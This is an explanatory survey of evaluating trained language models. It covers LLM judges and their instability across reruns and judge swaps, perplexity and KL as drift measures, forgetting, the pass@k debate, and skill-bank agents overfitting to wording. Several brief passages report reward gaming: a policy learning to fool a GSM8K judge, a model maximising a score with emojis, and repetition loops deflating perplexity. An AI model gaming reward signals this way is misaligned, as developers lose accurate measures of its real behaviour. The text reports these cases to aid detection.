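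Evaluating a single training method may not require a leaderboard baseline. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing a new method directly with the existing one it is meant to improve on. Indirect scores can hide differences between models. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had similar overall win rates on mathematics and coding because both failed some hard questions, yet GPT-4 was clearly better in a direct comparison.

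### Reference answers

Some judges also receive a reference answer to check the other answers against. This helps most when the judge can't reliably solve the problem itself. On a small set of mathematics questions in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, GPT-4 misjudged 70% of cases with the default prompt. Wrong answers in the prompt misled it even on problems it could solve. The failure rate fell to 15% when GPT-4 first solved each problem separately and then received its own solution as a reference.

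An early benchmark in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) used both a reference answer and a baseline. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the reference answer after reading answers by three models, then used it to compare each new model with the baseline, GPT-3.5 Turbo. A poor baseline answer makes one comparison too easy for every model, whereas a wrong reference answer can make the judge prefer the wrong response.

Arena-Hard's judge writes its own reference answer every time it compares two responses, so the reference can differ between runs and changes whenever someone replaces the judge. A stored reference answer stays the same, but a policy trained against the judge can still learn to fool it, as one did with Ackermann and colleagues' GSM8K judge, which had the correct answers.

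### Replacing or rerunning the judge

Arena-Hard's scores changed a lot when Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as the judge, even though they kept the baseline and all the answers the same.

| Model | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Claude 3 Opus as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 60.4 | 71.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46.8 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 37.9 | 30.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 24.8 | 34.7 |
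| Yi-34B | 23.1 | 46.6 |

When Claude replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Yi-34B went from well below the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to well above it. Claude also rated its own family of models higher, but self-preference can't explain the gains of Yi-34B or GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues found that Claude rarely called one answer much better than another and treated mistakes in code and mathematics as minor, which helps weaker models. They measured 89.1% agreement with people's rankings when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and 66.7% when Claude was.

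Two judges can give a model nearly the same overall score while disagreeing on many individual prompts. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) held two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard v2.0 prompts fixed and varied only the judging. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge moved the candidate model's score by 0.18 points but changed the outcome (win, loss or tie) on 38.3% of the prompts. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 35.0% of the outcomes and lowered the score by about four points.

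Much of this disagreement also appears when a single judge repeats the evaluation. Yorke ran GPT-4.1 three times with identical instructions, a fixed model version and the temperature at zero, which should minimize randomness. On average, 21.2% of outcomes differed between two runs. Most changes were on close calls, and they went in both directions, so the overall score moved by only about a point. That was enough to move the candidate between 7th and 11th place among 28 models.

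A judge's unreliable verdicts affect training as well as leaderboards. When a developer uses the judge to label preference pairs, errors that would cancel in an average remain in the individual labels. Repeating each comparison would identify many of the unreliable verdicts.

However, a judge can be consistent without being accurate. In another setup, Yorke had the judge give only its verdict, without reasoning, checking for errors or writing a reference answer. Just 5.6% of outcomes then changed between runs, but ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% and the candidate's score fell by 4.1 points. The judge was more consistent partly because it stopped distinguishing between many of the answers. Since several instructions changed at once, the experiment doesn't show how much the reference answer contributed.

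### The base model's likelihood as a coherence score

The starting model can serve as a yardstick without generating any answers. One method is to measure how well it predicts the trained policy's text, using perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the starting model gives each token. It is usually low for fluent text and very high for gibberish.

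Repetition can give strange text a low perplexity under the starting model. Suppose a policy writes a strange sentence on which the starting model has an average loss of 4 nats per token, a perplexity of about 55, and then repeats it 19 times. With the sentence already in context, the starting model can predict each copy almost perfectly, at perhaps 0.05 nats per token. The average over all 20 copies is about 0.25 nats per token, a perplexity of 1.3, so the loop scores as far more natural than ordinary prose.

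Roe and colleagues ran into this problem when their models began to repeat themselves. They added a block perplexity, which scores a short slice of text without giving the model the preceding text. Each copy of the strange sentence would then score 4 nats per token again. This works only if the repeated unit is at least about as long as the slice. A row of identical emojis is predictable within any slice, so they also counted the share of characters that were emojis. One supervised model had reached nearly the maximum luckiness score by writing almost nothing but lucky emojis.

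The KL from the starting model has a related weakness when developers average it over tokens. Inside a loop, the policy may be certain of the next token while the starting model gives it a probability of 95%. The KL for that token is only 0.05 nats, so averaging over a long loop can dilute a large change at the point where the loop began. Summing the KL over the whole response avoids this.

### Distance from the base model and forgetting

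KL from the starting model does seem to predict one kind of harm, forgetting. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal fine-tuned models on a new task in many ways and measured how much of their old ability they lost. The best predictor of this loss was KL(π₀‖π), measured only on prompts from the new task, where π₀ is the starting model and π is the fine-tuned one. The R² of 0.96 in the first section comes from a toy experiment with small image classifiers. For language models, it was about 0.71.

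This KL divergence takes the starting model as its first argument, the reverse of the usual RLHF penalty, so it is large when the policy has almost stopped doing something the starting model often did, as happens in forgetting. But in the toy experiment, the usual order predicted forgetting nearly as well, so the direction may matter less in practice than in theory.

Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning when both reached the same performance on the new task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal attribute this to reinforcement learning's use of the policy's own responses for training, which tends to lead to a solution close to the starting model. Their toy task had many correct labelings, and supervised training on the one closest to the starting model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests that distance from the starting model matters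 more than the algorithm.

A developer can compute this KL from the saved starting model and some prompts, without any old test data. But converting nats into lost accuracy requires a curve from experiments on a similar model and task. That curve also covers only the loss of old skills. A policy could learn to exploit a reward model while its KL stays small and it forgets very little.

### Whether training adds abilities

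The base model is also the baseline in a dispute about what models learn from reinforcement learning. Researchers often measure a model's range of abilities by pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The ranking of two models can reverse as k, the number of attempts per problem, grows. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while the trained model always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt, the trained model leads by 80% to 2%. From 80 attempts onward, the base model is ahead, and with 256 it solves 99% of the problems.

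Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this kind of reversal in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*. Across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128. The base models also assigned high likelihood to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had mostly made existing solutions more frequent and had lost some of the rarer ones. Learning from a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did add new abilities.

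One reply is that a correct answer can be a lucky guess. Answers to the AIME competition problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the correct answer to 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if a language model also judged the reasoning to be correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than its base model on AIME for every number of attempts they tested. The result depends on how accurately the language model judges reasoning.

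NVIDIA's ProRL team replied that earlier runs were too short. After longer training, their model solved some logic puzzles that the starting model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak, but on some mathematics tests the trained model solved a narrower range of problems than the starting model. Formatting may explain some of the puzzle results, since a starting model that formats its answers incorrectly can fail every attempt even if its reasoning is sometimes right.

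Part of the disagreement is over definitions. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts the base model would write any solution. "Beyond the base model" can only mean beyond what it finds in a limited number of attempts. If training raises the chance of a solution from one in a billion to one in two, few people would object to calling that a new ability, although in the formula for the training objective's exact optimum, the change is a reweighting of the base model's probabilities.

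The two sides also studied different training runs, so their findings can both be true. Short runs may narrow the range of solutions, while longer runs with resets and more varied tasks extend it. None of these experiments can show a general limit on reinforcement learning, since all used models from 2025 or earlier. Pass@k at a large k still works as a check on drift, because it can reveal the loss of coverage described in the section on resets even when pass@1 is rising.

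### Agents tested only with their own skill bank

Some agents train together with a skill bank, a collection of written instructions that they draw from past attempts and read before new tasks. *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers test such agents only with the bank from the end of training. After deployment, people may edit the instructions much more often than they retrain the agent.

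CODA, an audit published in October 2026, examined four of these methods. A language model rewrote each final bank of skills in three ways: one version kept the meaning but changed the wording, one left out steps or added irrelevant material, and one gave a wrong strategy. The agent received the same selection of skills each time, so only their text changed. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. Mind2Web tests how well agents use websites, and AMC23 is a set of competition mathematics problems.

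| Method and benchmark | Original bank | Reworded | Incomplete | Misleading | No skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillRL, ALFWorld | 88.8 | 78.6 | 79.3 | 79.5 | 74.5 |
| SkillRL, WebShop | 52.4 | 51.5 | 47.4 | 51.7 | 45.9 |
| ReSkill, ScienceWorld | 50.3 | 39.4 | 47.7 | 47.7 | 34.2 |
| ReSkill, ALFWorld | 76.9 | 64.3 | 66.6 | 65.4 | 63.3 |
| Evolving-RL, Mind2Web | 25.2 | 23.2 | 20.3 | 20.4 | 15.8 |
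| ARISE, AMC23 | 87.4 | 82.5 | 81.5 | 80.9 | 75.3 |

In the worst of the three cases, damaging the bank lowered success by 4.9 to 12.6 points, erasing 52% to 93% of its benefit over having no skills. Surprisingly, rewording alone did the most harm in three of the six rows, more than giving the agent a wrong strategy. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that the policies had overfitted to the bank's wording rather than its meaning.

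The averages hide some of the change, as they did for Arena-Hard's judges. Rewording SkillRL's bank for WebShop lowered success by only 0.9 points but changed the outcome on about 17% of the tasks, whereas two runs with the original bank differed on about 8%.

To see when the dependence arose, Feng and colleagues kept the final bank and its rewritten versions fixed and tested checkpoints from different stages of training. In five of the six settings, the policy became significantly more sensitive to at least one kind of rewriting during training. They attribute this to the methods' shared rule of keeping a change to the bank only if it helps the current policy. They prove that if the final choice were made from all possible rewordings, no rewording could improve the result. This is close to true by definition, and it doesn't predict how large the losses will be.

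The audit also doesn't isolate the effect of training the policy and bank together, because all four methods do so. A policy trained with a fixed bank might depend just as much on the bank's wording. Taking the lowest of three noisy scores also makes the worst case look slightly worse than it is. Feng and colleagues suggest training with many versions of the bank instead of one, but they haven't tested whether an agent trained this way would keep its peak score.
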